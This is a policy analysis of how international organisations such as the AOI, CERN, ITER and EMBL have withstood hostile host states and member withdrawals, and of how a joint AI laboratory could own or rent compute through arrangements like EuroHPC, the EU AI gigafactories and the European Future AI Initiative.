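Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization (AOI) on 29 April 1975 to build an Arab arms industry. According to a 1981 study from IAI, an Italian institute for international affairs, the members contributed equally to its initial capital of $1,040 million. The three Gulf states each contributed $260 million in cash. Egypt contributed four military factories, which it placed under the AOI's administration.

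The AOI was a legal person, and its treaty excluded the members' domestic laws. On paper, its factories were as well protected from the Egyptian government as CERN's accelerators are from the Swiss government. But the factories were in Egypt, and the Gulf states' contribution was money.

Egypt signed its peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, and the Gulf states broke off relations with Egypt. In May Saudi Arabia announced that the AOI would cease to exist. The newspaper report *Egypt learns to live without Arab help* quotes a British businessman whose company was to build factories for the organisation. He received a cheque for £1 million in the morning and by three in the afternoon was told to pack up and go home. About 12,000 workers stood to lose their jobs, and Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Westland Helicopters stood to lose business worth about $400 million.

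Egypt did not accept that the organisation had ended. It passed domestic legislation to continue the AOI under the same name, and kept the factories running. Egypt Independent reports that the Gulf states withdrew their capital and that the Egyptian body kept the privileges that came with its international origins. Egypt did not have to take the factories by force, because the people who worked in them and guarded them were already Egyptian.

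Westland had formed a joint company with the AOI to make helicopters in Egypt, and it began arbitration against the AOI and all four states. The arbitrators decided that the states had accepted arbitration through the AOI's constitution. Egypt appealed in Switzerland, where the arbitration took place. According to a casebook chapter, *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court partly reversed the decision in July 1988. It held that the AOI was a separate legal person, so its agreement to arbitrate did not bind Egypt.

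Westland could not pursue the state that held the factories because of the AOI's legal personality, which should have kept that state from controlling them. Westland could still pursue the AOI itself, and it won an award.

Westland turned the award into an English court judgment and obtained provisional orders that could require six London banks to pay Westland money they owed the AOI. The Egyptian body then intervened, claiming to be the same organisation, or its successor, under Egyptian law (case summary, *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*, 1995). Egypt justified that law by arguing that the other members had broken the treaty and that it had acted out of necessity.

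In August 1994 Mr Justice Colman held that international law, not Egyptian law, determined whether the AOI still existed and who could represent it. He also held that an English court could not judge whether the other states' conduct justified Egypt's legislation. The Egyptian statute was therefore enough to give Egypt control of factories on its territory, but the Egyptian body could not rely on it in London to claim to be the AOI that the treaty had created.

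The other members eventually gave up on the AOI, and in 1993 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates returned their shares, valued at $1.8 billion, to Egypt (Wikipedia, *Arab Organization for Industrialization*). The AOI is still based in Cairo, and in February 2025 its chairman said that it had 14 companies and factories and was negotiating with Emirati investors over three new factories (Eye of Riyadh, *AOI in negotiations with Emirati investors to establish three new factories*, 2025).

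### The East African Community divides its railways

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda set up the East African Community by treaty in 1967. It ran a common market and owned the region's railways, harbours, airline and postal service through four corporations. The members deliberately spread the headquarters across the three countries, with the railways and airline in Nairobi, the harbours in Dar es Salaam, the postal service in Kampala and the Community itself in Arusha, in northern Tanzania.

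The East African Community's political leadership stopped working together years before its finances failed. After Idi Amin seized power in Uganda in January 1971, President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to sit with him, and the three presidents never met again as the Community's supreme authority. The corporations kept working, but their regional offices held back revenue they owed to headquarters. The shared airline stopped flying early in 1977, Kenya started its own, and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. The members then failed to agree a budget for the year beginning in July, and the Community ended.

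Each government kept the assets on its own territory and turned them into national corporations. Kenya did well because the railways' main workshops and the airline's base were in Nairobi. In practice, locomotives belonged to whichever country they were in when the service broke down.

The legal division of the assets took another seven years. Victor Umbricht, a Swiss diplomat found with the World Bank's help, mediated between the three governments, which signed a settlement in May 1984. It left the physical assets where they were and set each state's fair share of the total at 42 per cent for Kenya, 32 per cent for Tanzania and 26 per cent for Uganda. Kenya and Tanzania agreed to compensate Uganda because they held more than their shares. Some former employees in Tanzania were still fighting for their pensions in the 2000s.

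Spreading headquarters across three countries did not save the East African Community. It meant that each member kept something, and so lost less than the Gulf states did in Egypt, but the railway was worse for being divided among three owners. The East African Development Bank in Kampala survived and is still lending. It had its own charter and capital, and in 1980 the members re-enacted the charter as a separate treaty, so the bank no longer depended on the Community.

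### The International Investment Bank leaves Budapest

The Soviet Union and its allies founded the International Investment Bank in Moscow in 1970. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to Budapest, where Hungary granted it immunities. American officials worried that these would give cover to Russian spies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria announced that they would leave, but Hungary, which held about a quarter of the capital, stayed.

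On 12 April 2023 the United States imposed sanctions on the bank and three of its current or former executives, one of them Hungarian. The Hungarian government announced the next day that it was withdrawing, because the sanctions had made the bank's work pointless. Within a week the bank said it could no longer operate in Hungary and would move its headquarters back to Russia.

Viktor Orbán's government had defended the bank for four years, but its promises gave the bank little protection once a more powerful ally objected. A host's reliability therefore depends partly on which other governments can put pressure on it, and founders should consider that as well as the host's own politics.

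The bank fared better than the AOI in that it could move its legal existence and most of its business to Moscow, because its main assets were loans, securities and records. A laboratory with a reactor or an accelerator could not have moved. The bank still lost access to Western banks and markets, and the members that had left would have to recover their capital from an institution in Russia.

### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

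A host can also stop an organisation's work by enforcing its ordinary law. French nuclear safety law binds ITER, and the regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), required ITER to get its approval before certain irreversible steps. One of these "hold points" was welding the first sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot gas.

On 25 January 2022 the ASN refused to release the hold point. It questioned whether the shielding would protect workers from radiation, and whether the foundations could bear the extra concrete that better shielding might need. It also wanted ITER to show that it could weld the sections together properly, because some had arrived with edges that did not match the design.

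ITER could not claim immunity, so it continued with work that did not need the approval. In May it lowered the first vessel section into the reactor pit. In November it announced that the edges of the vessel sections needed repair and that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the thermal shields, which keep heat away from the magnets. It lifted the section out again in 2023. A new schedule in 2024 moved the start of research from 2025 to 2034.

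The regulator was right about the edges, and the repairs would have been much harder after welding. It had no obvious political motive, since France gains jobs and contracts from the project and French law makes the regulator independent of ministers. The defects caused most of the delay, not the refusal.

Still, a hostile French government would have the same legal power. The treaty binds ITER to the host state's "applicable" law, which parliament can change, and does not require France to treat ITER like its own nuclear sites. An excessive rule would be hard to challenge because a dispute over the ITER treaty goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

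CERN negotiated better terms. Until 2011 it had to follow different radiation rules on the French and Swiss parts of the same machines. A new agreement, in force from 16 September 2011 (Swiss Federal Council, 2010), lets CERN write a single set of rules for the whole site. According to the draft CERN presented, the French and Swiss authorities certify that these rules protect people as well as their own would, taking CERN's operating needs into account. The three sides meet at least twice a year, and a single arbitrator decides disputes they cannot settle. The hosts can still inspect the site and act for their own security, but a regulator who refused to certify a rule might have to justify the refusal to an arbitrator outside the government.

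### Can founders protect an organisation from its host?

One remedy is to forbid the host to leave. Article 26 of the ITER treaty bars Euratom, the host party, from withdrawing. France, which Article 1 calls only the "Host State", did not join the treaty in its own name, so it has no membership to give up. It has duties under the treaty because Euratom's agreements bind the member states, as the European Commission noted in its decision.

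France could escape its obligations under the ITER treaty only by leaving Euratom, as Britain did in 2020 when it left the European Union. Article 21 applies the ITER treaty to the territories that the Euratom treaty covers, which would no longer include the reactor site. Euratom would still be unable to withdraw, but it would have to provide ITER with a site in a country that was no longer a member. France's own headquarters agreement with ITER would continue until it was terminated.

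That is unlikely, and in the meantime ITER has a protection that CERN lacks. If France broke its obligations, the European Commission could take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can order a member state to pay fines. The French government usually obeys the court because it depends on the rest of EU law. This probably restrains France more than Article 26 does, since a host that cannot leave can still obstruct the project. But the Commission would decide whether to sue, and ITER's other members could not bring the case themselves.

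CERN's site crosses the border between France and Switzerland, so neither host holds a complete laboratory. The tunnel of the Large Hadron Collider is mostly in France, but its particles start in older machines, including the Proton Synchrotron of 1959, which CERN built on its original Swiss land. If the French government seized the tunnel or the Swiss government seized the older machines, it could not run the collider without the equipment in the other country.

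This makes seizure pointless but obstruction no harder. Either country could stop the collider by closing its own part, so CERN needs two friendly governments where most organisations need one. The border also complicates daily operations. Under the Swiss Federal Council text, CERN may not build above ground within ten metres of a marked stretch of the border on the French side, or two metres on the Swiss side, unless both governments agree to an exception. French officials on duty can enter through the Swiss gate. Police of either country can pursue a suspect across the site in an emergency, but must hand over anyone they arrest to the other country's officers. These rules work because France and Switzerland have been on good terms throughout CERN's existence, so founders should not expect the same from two countries that distrust each other.

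EMBL has sites in five countries. Its founding agreement (United Nations, 1974) puts the headquarters in Heidelberg, and its other sites are in Hamburg, Grenoble, Rome, Barcelona and Hinxton, near Cambridge. EMBL has a headquarters agreement with Germany and a separate agreement with France on its privileges and immunities there. If France ended its agreement, the laboratory's position in Germany would not change. A hostile host could take at most what is on its own territory.

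The damage a host state could do to EMBL depends on the site. Heidelberg has the central administration and the largest group of laboratories, so Germany could do far more damage than Spain. Hamburg and Grenoble rely on X-ray sources that belong to neighbouring institutes, which EMBL could not take with it if it left. Hinxton runs databases that biologists around the world use. These are easier to protect, because Hinxton exchanges its DNA sequence records every day with partner centres in the United States and Japan, so each centre has a copy.

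An organisation has the best chance of surviving a hostile host if it has sites in several countries, but this is possible only if its work can be divided or duplicated. ITER is a single reactor, so it can't be split between sites. An organisation whose main assets are data, or several similar data centres, could spread them across countries. Its founders would have to pay for spare capacity in advance and keep working copies outside the main host country. Otherwise they could end up like the AOI's Gulf members, who had equal rights in the factories but no way of reaching them.

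## Have such organisations outlasted political change in their member states?

The Arab Organization for Industrialization and the East African Community both broke up when their members' governments fell out. Scientific organisations have a better record. CERN kept Greece as a member through the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 and carried on after two other members left, though it nearly lost a third member in 2009. It is hard to say how much of that record is due to the legal form.

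### How often international organisations end

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 international organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She counted an organisation as dead if its members had dissolved it, another body had replaced or absorbed it, or it had shown no activity for ten years. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, were dead, a figure that Debre and Dijkstra (2020) cite in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*.

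The figure overstates how much cooperation ended, because about a hundred of the dead organisations had merged with another or passed their work to a successor. These include the two European space bodies that combined in 1975 to form the European Space Agency. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) examined 26 major organisations that had closed and found that legal arrangements and assets carried over into other bodies in 21 cases.

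Eilstrup-Sangiovanni then used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a given feature raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending at any time. Regional organisations in Europe were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. Technical and scientific organisations had some of the lowest risks. Organisations with many members also had a lower risk, though this may partly be because successful organisations attract members. The risk also fell with age. Half of the organisations that ended did so within twenty years of their founding, and the risk levelled off after about fifty.

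Of the 47 international organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the First World War or in the decade after it, but only about one in nine of the technical ones did. A later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, extended the data to 2016, added case studies and found that external shocks were a leading reason organisations ended.

CERN and EMBL are therefore in a region where organisations end more often, but work in a field where they end less often. CERN, at more than seventy years old, has passed the ages of highest risk, while ITER, at nineteen, has not. A joint AI laboratory would be new and probably small, and its scientific subject might not protect it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the survival of technical bodies to their low political stakes and obvious usefulness to members. Governments would probably see an AI laboratory as closer to a security organisation,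 and security organisations end more often than any other kind if those replaced by a successor are not counted as having ended.

### Which features go with survival

Debre and Dijkstra studied the design of 150 organisations, sampled from a list of 534. They balanced the sample by region and subject and deliberately included the most prominent organisations, such as the UN and NATO. They recorded from the founding treaties whether each organisation had a withdrawal clause, an amendment procedure or expiry date, a precise mandate and majority voting. They also recorded how strong its institutions were, for example whether it could settle disputes, and whether it had more than 50 staff. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had ceased to exist outright, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had become part of another organisation.

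Staff size was the feature most clearly linked to whether an organisation died. In the fullest model for the years since 1945, the estimates imply that an organisation with more than 50 staff had about a tenth of a smaller one's risk of dying. For the whole period since 1815, the risk was about a quarter of a smaller one's. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. Stronger institutions made replacement less likely but did not clearly reduce the risk of death. Wars between members, falling national incomes and the members' level of democracy had no measurable effect on replacement or death.

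The study also found no link between withdrawal clauses and the deaths of organisations. This is weak evidence about the effect of ITER's rules on leaving, because the researchers recorded only whether a treaty had such a clause, not how slow or expensive it made the exit. They had 36 deaths to analyse, so they could also have missed a moderate effect.

The link between staff size and survival is less secure than it looks. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. They classed an organisation as small where the literature did not indicate a sizeable secretariat, so some failed organisations may have been classed as small because they left few records. They checked older yearbooks and found that few organisations crossed the 50-staff line during their lives, but this does not remove the problem.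 They also accept that causation may run the other way, since powerful states may invest most in the organisations they intend to keep.

These studies cannot isolate the effect of the legal form because they include only organisations that have it, and no projects without it, such as the International Space Station. Debre and Dijkstra's variables do not record whether an organisation owned its equipment or had immunity from its members' courts. A proper test would compare projects with similar costs, subjects and members, some with the legal form and some without. Even then, the governments most committed to a project would probably be the ones to choose a treaty, and their projects might have survived without one.

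### How often members leave

States withdraw from international organisations less often than the news suggests, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*. They found 488 exits since 1914, including suspensions, in news archives and other records. States withdrew voluntarily 387 times between 1914 and 2022, or between three and four times a year across all countries and organisations. By their count, states carried out about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of those that left came back. News archives probably miss some quiet departures from obscure bodies, but newspapers would report a member leaving a large laboratory.

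Countries were more likely to leave if their preferences had moved away from those of the other members or if their power was declining. The researchers found no systematic link between leaving and having a nationalist or populist government, and many such governments stay in the organisations they criticise. They also did not find that countries leave strongly institutionalised organisations more or less often than weakly institutionalised ones. Other researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority over their members lose more of them.

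Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move, so the notice period matters because it gives members time to negotiate. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. It obtained lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. Most organisations require six months to a year of notice. CERN and ITER require at least a year, which leaves more time for a compromise or an election.

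*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024) uses data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. On average, withdrawals did not lead to an organisation's death, and even several withdrawals had no strong link with it. The exit of a founding member raised the risk, but the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, perhaps because the remaining members carried out reforms or the country later returned.

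The average is a poor guide to ITER, because all seven of its members are founders and each makes parts that the reactor needs. The only founder CERN has lost is Yugoslavia, which paid a small share of the budget and left in 1961.

### Brexit and the European science bodies

Brexit allows a closer comparison, because a single political change affected one country's place in several scientific bodies at once. The UK left the European Union, and with it Euratom, on 31 January 2020 (ITER, 2023). It remained a member of CERN, EMBL, the European Space Agency and the European Southern Observatory. The UK is a party in its own name to the treaty of each organisation, so leaving the EU had no legal effect on these memberships and ministers did not have to negotiate to keep them.

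The UK took part in ITER through Euratom, never as a member in its own right, so it lost its means of taking part when it left Euratom. British companies could no longer bid for ITER contracts, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023). British staff and firms already working on the project needed the ITER Council's approval to renew their contracts. Switzerland had also taken part through Euratom, and ITER had generally stopped making new contracts with Swiss citizens and companies.

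Space research shows the same difference. British membership of the European Space Agency continued without a break, but the UK had to negotiate its way back into Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme. The agreement, reached in September 2023, also covered Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund (UK government, *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal*, 2023).

That agreement left out Euratom, so the UK's absence from ITER became a choice. Saving money does not explain the choice well, because the government promised up to £650 million by 2027 for fusion research and industry at home. It may have preferred to spend the money on British companies.

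Lobbying explains more of the UK government's decision not to return to Euratom. The government said the decision matched the preferences of the British fusion sector, and the Fusion Industry Association's *Statement of support for the UK Government's new fusion development* (2023) welcomed the national programme as an alternative to Euratom. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority welcomed the clarity the decision provided, although another respondent wanted a new bilateral relationship with ITER. If the fusion industry had campaigned to return, the government might have included Euratom in the deal.

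But the industry preferred this partly because it had been shut out. The European Commission, in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, said the UK had concluded that its industry's long absence from the programmes "cannot be reversed". By then ITER's members had placed most of the large contracts. Nick Walkden, the UK director of the Fusion Industry Association, told Science|Business that the decision might have been very different if British firms had been able to keep bidding. The UK lost its place in 2020 because of the legal route, and three years outside had made returning less attractive by the time it decided not to rejoin in 2023.

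The comparison is weaker evidence of how well separate treaties would withstand a government that wanted to leave the organisations. The 2016 referendum was about the EU, and no British government since then has tried to leave CERN. Separate treaties protected the UK's place in the other organisations from the side effects of the dispute over the EU. The founders of a joint laboratory could get the same protection by having each country join in its own name, rather than through a regional body that it might leave for other reasons.

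It would now be difficult for the UK to return to ITER. All seven members, including Russia, would have to approve a cooperation agreement like those of Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan. Countries with these agreements have no vote and negotiate their access to inventions project by project.

### Spain leaves CERN, and Austria almost does

Spain joined CERN in 1961, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, and the same regime withdrew it in 1969, mainly because of the cost. Spain rejoined in 1983, eight years after Franco's death, under an elected government that was also negotiating to join the European Community. The change of regime therefore helped to bring Spain back.

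Austria came close to leaving CERN forty years after Spain did. On 7 May 2009 its science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that it would withdraw after fifty years as a member. He said that the annual contribution of about €20 million took up 70 per cent of Austria's money for international research institutes and would be better spent on other European projects, according to *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009). CERN was then preparing to restart the Large Hadron Collider, which Austria had helped to build.

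Austrian physicists immediately started a petition against the CERN pull-out. It had more than 1,500 signatures when Physics World published *Austrian physicists protest at CERN pull-out*, and more than 32,000 by 19 May, according to *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009). The physicists warned that they would become second-class citizens at the laboratory.

Hahn could not withdraw Austria on his own, because the decision needed the unanimous agreement of the cabinet and the approval of parliament. He belonged to the conservative partner in a coalition led by the Social Democrats. On 18 May the Social Democratic chancellor, Werner Faymann, said that his party's ministers would not vote to leave, so the question never reached parliament. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* quotes Hahn as conceding, "If an agreement can't be reached, things stay as they are."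 *Hahn's False Move* (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009) describes the press conference that he and Faymann held together that day.

Both governments complained about the cost, so cost alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Austria had many physicists who could campaign in a free press, and a coalition partner with a veto. Spain under Franco had few particle physicists and no coalition. The petition probably mattered because it gave Faymann a popular reason to use a veto he already had. It might have achieved much less if Hahn's party had governed alone.

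CERN's convention allowed Austria to leave, and if the government had given notice in 2009, its membership would have ended at the close of 2010. The treaty helped indirectly, because membership would continue unless the Austrian state formally ended it, which Austrian rules made difficult. If Hahn had been funding a cooperation programme from his ministry's budget, he could probably have cancelled it without asking the cabinet.

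Legal protection against withdrawal varies from country to country. In January 2026 a single presidential order was enough to start the American withdrawals. Founders cannot rewrite their members' constitutions, but they could ask each member to pass a law requiring parliament's approval before it leaves. A later parliament could repeal that law, but would have to do so publicly.

### Russia at CERN and ITER

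After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most of the governments that run CERN wanted to reduce their scientific ties with it. Russia had worked with the laboratory for decades without becoming a member. It had observer status, which let it attend Council meetings, and a cooperation agreement that ran for fixed terms.

The CERN Council, in which Russia had no vote, suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. It later decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which ended on 30 November 2024. Hundreds of scientists attached to Russian institutes lost their access to CERN, though those who had moved to institutes elsewhere could continue. CERN also had to find replacements for equipment that Russian institutes had promised for an upgrade of the collider.

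CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, despite objections from Ukraine, an associate member of CERN. Russia hosts the institute and pays most of its budget, but the institute is an international organisation with other member states. This legal form probably helped it, because the CERN Council could treat it as distinct from the Russian state.

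ITER has kept Russia as a full member since the invasion of Ukraine, with a seat and a vote on its Council. The ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member, and the other six could not add one without Russia's consent, because every party must approve an amendment. The general law of treaties allows the other parties, if they all agree, to end a treaty with a state that has seriously broken it. But the invasion did not break the ITER treaty, and Russia has continued to meet its obligations under it. In September 2023 it was still delivering the components it owed, after some delays the previous year.

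Besides the legal difference, the other members' need for Russia may also explain why it stayed in ITER. The project depended on Russian parts, including one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets, and replacing Russia would have required money and years of work from the others. CERN could manage more easily without Russian equipment. On the space station, mutual need has kept Russia and its partners together without an international organisation, and it might have kept ITER's members together without one too.

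The treaty mattered more for decisions about the future. CERN's members could decide Russia's status without consulting it, but ITER's members need Russia's consent even to bring in the UK as an associate. Russia can also block any other decision that requires unanimity, and it keeps its research licences. The other members cannot remove a hostile government because of the same rules that stop it from rewriting the treaty.

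Some organisations can act against a member. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, can expel members under its statute for serious violations of its principles, and it expelled Russia within a month of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also record that Russia was suspended from the Council of the Baltic Sea States and the UN World Tourism Organization.

CERN's convention has a narrower rule, which lets two-thirds of the member states end the membership of a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under the convention. That would cover a refusal to pay, but probably not an invasion of another country.

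An unwanted member would be a greater problem in a laboratory whose members had access to the weights of a powerful AI model, so its founders would have good reason to include a procedure for suspension, though they would find it hard to agree on one. If a simple majority could suspend a member, a government might refuse to join for fear of being outvoted. If all the other members had to agree, a single ally of the accused government could block the suspension. China and India belong to ITER and have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, so ITER probably could not have suspended Russia in 2022 under a unanimity rule.

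## Could an international organisation own the compute of a joint AI laboratory?

An international organisation could own AI chips as easily as CERN owns accelerators. A short clause on acquiring property, like the one in the ITER treaty, would be enough. However, chips become outdated much faster than accelerators. CERN still uses a machine it completed in 1959, but an AI laboratory that kept the same chips for ten years would fall far behind its competitors. Owning its chips therefore protects a laboratory for about five years, after which it needs its members to pay for new ones.

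### Owning, renting or borrowing

A joint laboratory could buy machines, rent them from a company, or be given time on machines that its members own. Suppose it uses 100,000 chips, and a member that provides 30 per cent of the money or the machines leaves.

| | Laboratory owns the machines | Laboratory rents them | Members lend hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has title | The laboratory | A company | Members or their computing centres |
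| Chips available just after the member leaves | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| What the others must replace | 30 per cent of the money for power, repairs and new chips | 30 per cent of the rent | 30 per cent of the hours |
| Who else could cut off access | The host state | The company or its government | Any other member |

Borrowed hours are the weakest arrangement, and the loss could be worse than 30 per cent. Chips that train a large model exchange data constantly, so hours on several medium-sized machines cannot fully replace hours on one large machine. If the departing member had the only large machine, the laboratory might have to stop its largest training runs.

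Renting compute takes much less money at the start, and the laboratory can move to newer chips when its contract ends. But the provider has to obey its own government, and the International Criminal Court's trouble with American software suggests that this can quickly become a problem.

### EuroHPC, which owns supercomputers in other people's buildings

The nearest working model of joint ownership is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for researchers and companies. A joint undertaking is a body with legal personality that the EU sets up to run a shared research programme. The 2021 regulation on EuroHPC lists the EU, all 27 EU states, several neighbouring countries and two industry associations as members, and establishes it until the end of 2033.

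EuroHPC is the sole owner of its most powerful machines, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. It shares ownership of mid-range machines with public authorities in the states that host them.

A separate hosting entity, such as a national computing centre, houses and runs each machine. Its hosting agreement with EuroHPC covers the tests the machine must pass, the quality of service, liability, security and how computing hours are counted. Every January the hosting entity must send EuroHPC an audit report. EU law governs the agreement, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. EuroHPC is not liable for damage that the hosting entity causes in running the machine.

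The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and operating the most powerful machines, and the host state or a group of states pays the rest. Each funder's share of the computing hours matches its share of the cost. If a machine costs €500 million over its life and the EU pays €250 million, EuroHPC allocates half the hours and the host state gets the other half. For mid-range machines, the EU's share of both cost and hours is at most 35 per cent. Researchers across the EU can apply for the EU's hours, which are free for public bodies.

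Any member can leave EuroHPC on six months' notice, much less than ITER requires. A departing member still owes whatever EuroHPC had approved or incurred before the notice. An EU state that left would lose its seat on the governing board and its chance to host a machine, but its researchers could still apply for the EU's computing hours, because their eligibility depends on where they are based.

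If the host state left, the difficulty would be greater. EuroHPC would still own the machine, and its contract would not automatically end, because it is with the computing centre, not the government. The EU's protocol on privileges and immunities covers EuroHPC, so national authorities could not seize its property without permission from the Court of Justice. But the EuroHPC regulation requires these machines to be in participating EU states, so EuroHPC would have to negotiate the machine's future while the centre's staff, in the departing state, continued to run it.

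EuroHPC owns its supercomputers only temporarily. Five years after one of its most powerful machines passes its acceptance test, the governing board may transfer it to the hosting entity, sell it or scrap it. A hosting entity that takes over the machine must pay EuroHPC the machine's residual value. EuroHPC and the hosting entity split any scrapping costs equally. A mid-range machine passes to the hosting entity once EuroHPC has written off its full value.

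EuroHPC also limits any one country's dominance by making a state that already hosts a high-end or mid-range machine wait at least five years before bidding for the next generation. A joint AI laboratory could copy this rule so that its newest cluster is not always in the same country. A laboratory outside the EU system could not rely on EuroHPC's own machines, since the board may grant computing time to international organisations only in "duly justified cases".

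### The gigafactories, which private consortia will own

EuroHPC's sites are too small to train the largest models. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* extended EuroHPC's powers to "AI gigafactories", data centres for developing and running very large models. It also removed a requirement that EuroHPC's supercomputers focus on civilian applications.

The European Commission opened bidding for seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, which would give it about four times the computing power of the data centres now running in the EU (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors. It wants the sites to operate by mid-2028 (Euronews, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation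 AI technologies*).

Under the January regulation, EuroHPC could support a gigafactory by paying up to 17 per cent of the cost of its computing equipment and owning a matching share of that equipment for at least five years. It could instead promise to buy hours of computing time worth the same amount. The call for bids uses only the second option, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank. The private consortium that builds a gigafactory will therefore own the machines, and the EU and its member states will be customers.

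Buying hours is cheaper and less risky for the public at the start. Governments pay only when a site is running, so an unfinished gigafactory costs them little. Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, so if the EU contributes its full 17 per cent, public users will get hours worth at least 34 per cent of the equipment's cost.

Much of the €10 billion is not yet secured. Open Future puts the cost of each site at €4–5 billion or more, but the EU has so far committed only €1 billion in total. Another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027, which member governments have yet to adopt. Matching money from the states would bring the total to €10 billion.

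Governments will have vetoes over a gigafactory instead of legal title to it. Representatives of the Commission and of the states that pay for it must approve any change in its ultimate ownership, any relocation of critical assets outside the EU, and any agreement giving foreign users access that might threaten EU security. The company that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control.

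These vetoes may not cover all the capacity. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as the first big customers and keep operational control over what they provide to their own users. Open Future objects that these customers are likely to include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce, but the tender requires bidders to explain how they would widen their customer base over time.

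A joint laboratory that rented part of a gigafactory could take its data elsewhere when the contract ended, which is one advantage over owning the compute. But if the consortium that owned the gigafactory went bankrupt, its creditors could claim the chips, and the laboratory would have only a claim for the hours it was owed.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe has also announced a joint AI laboratory. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a non-profit research laboratory based on open science, meant for work that takes too long for private investors and needs more compute than universities have. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according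 to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI launched before it had its legal form. The Commission promised to speed up approval of a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a body with legal personality that the Commission can create at the request of at least three EU states. Until the Commission approves it, the consortium cannot own chips or sign contracts.

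Private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the group that owns Lidl, have promised €800 million over five years. The organisers expect to start with more than €1 billion. After the laboratory had paid its researchers for five years, the remainder would cover less than a quarter of the price of a €4–5 billion gigafactory, which probably explains why the states will provide the compute.

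The seven states plan to provide access to public machines amounting to 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that most AI laboratories use. The offer equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips could deliver each year's share in about six weeks. The value of the offer also depends on which chips the states provide, because an old GPU does much less work in an hour than a new one.

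This is the borrowed-hours arrangement, which leaves the project exposed if a member withdraws. If a state that supplied 30 per cent of the hours left, EFAI would lose 30 million hours a year, the equivalent of about 3,400 GPUs, and the state would keep the machines. The states could reduce the risk by signing five-year contracts with the new consortium, under which a government would owe the consortium money if it stopped providing hours. The announcement refers only to "planning" to provide the hours.

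EFAI's commitment to open science also gives it some protection, because work it has already published would remain available to the other members whatever happened to the compute hours.

### What ownership of the chips leaves out

A laboratory that owned all its chips would still need a reliable supply of electricity. A site with 100,000 chips might draw 150 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts a chip including cooling, which is more than ITER's continuous supply. An interruption would be more dangerous than high prices, although McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. At €100 per megawatt-hour, the power would cost about €130 million a year. A €4–5 billion site written off over five years would lose €800 million to €1 billion in value a year, so each day without power would waste more than €2 million.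 The founders should therefore put a guaranteed supply in the host-state agreement, as ITER's founders did in their treaty.

A shortage of spare parts would take longer to cause problems. Chips, cables and cooling equipment fail regularly in a cluster of this size, and Europe does not make many of the components data centres need. A laboratory could buy a reserve, but spares worth 5 per cent of a €10 billion cluster would cost €500 million and age as quickly as the chips in use.

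Chips also need software, usually owned by the supplier, including the programs that control them and divide work among them. The laboratory would be safer running this software on its own site, under licences that do not expire, than through a cloud service that a foreign company could suspend. The American contract for ITER's interferometer is a useful model for securing control software and spare parts.

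Finally, the exporting state keeps some power over the chips after the sale. Many of the components in European data centres are designed and made elsewhere, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, notes that the gigafactories' chips will still be American. American export law still applies to controlled chips after they leave the United States, and it can also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An export licence can restrict who uses the chips and where, and the owner may need new permission to move them to another country or transfer them to someone else.

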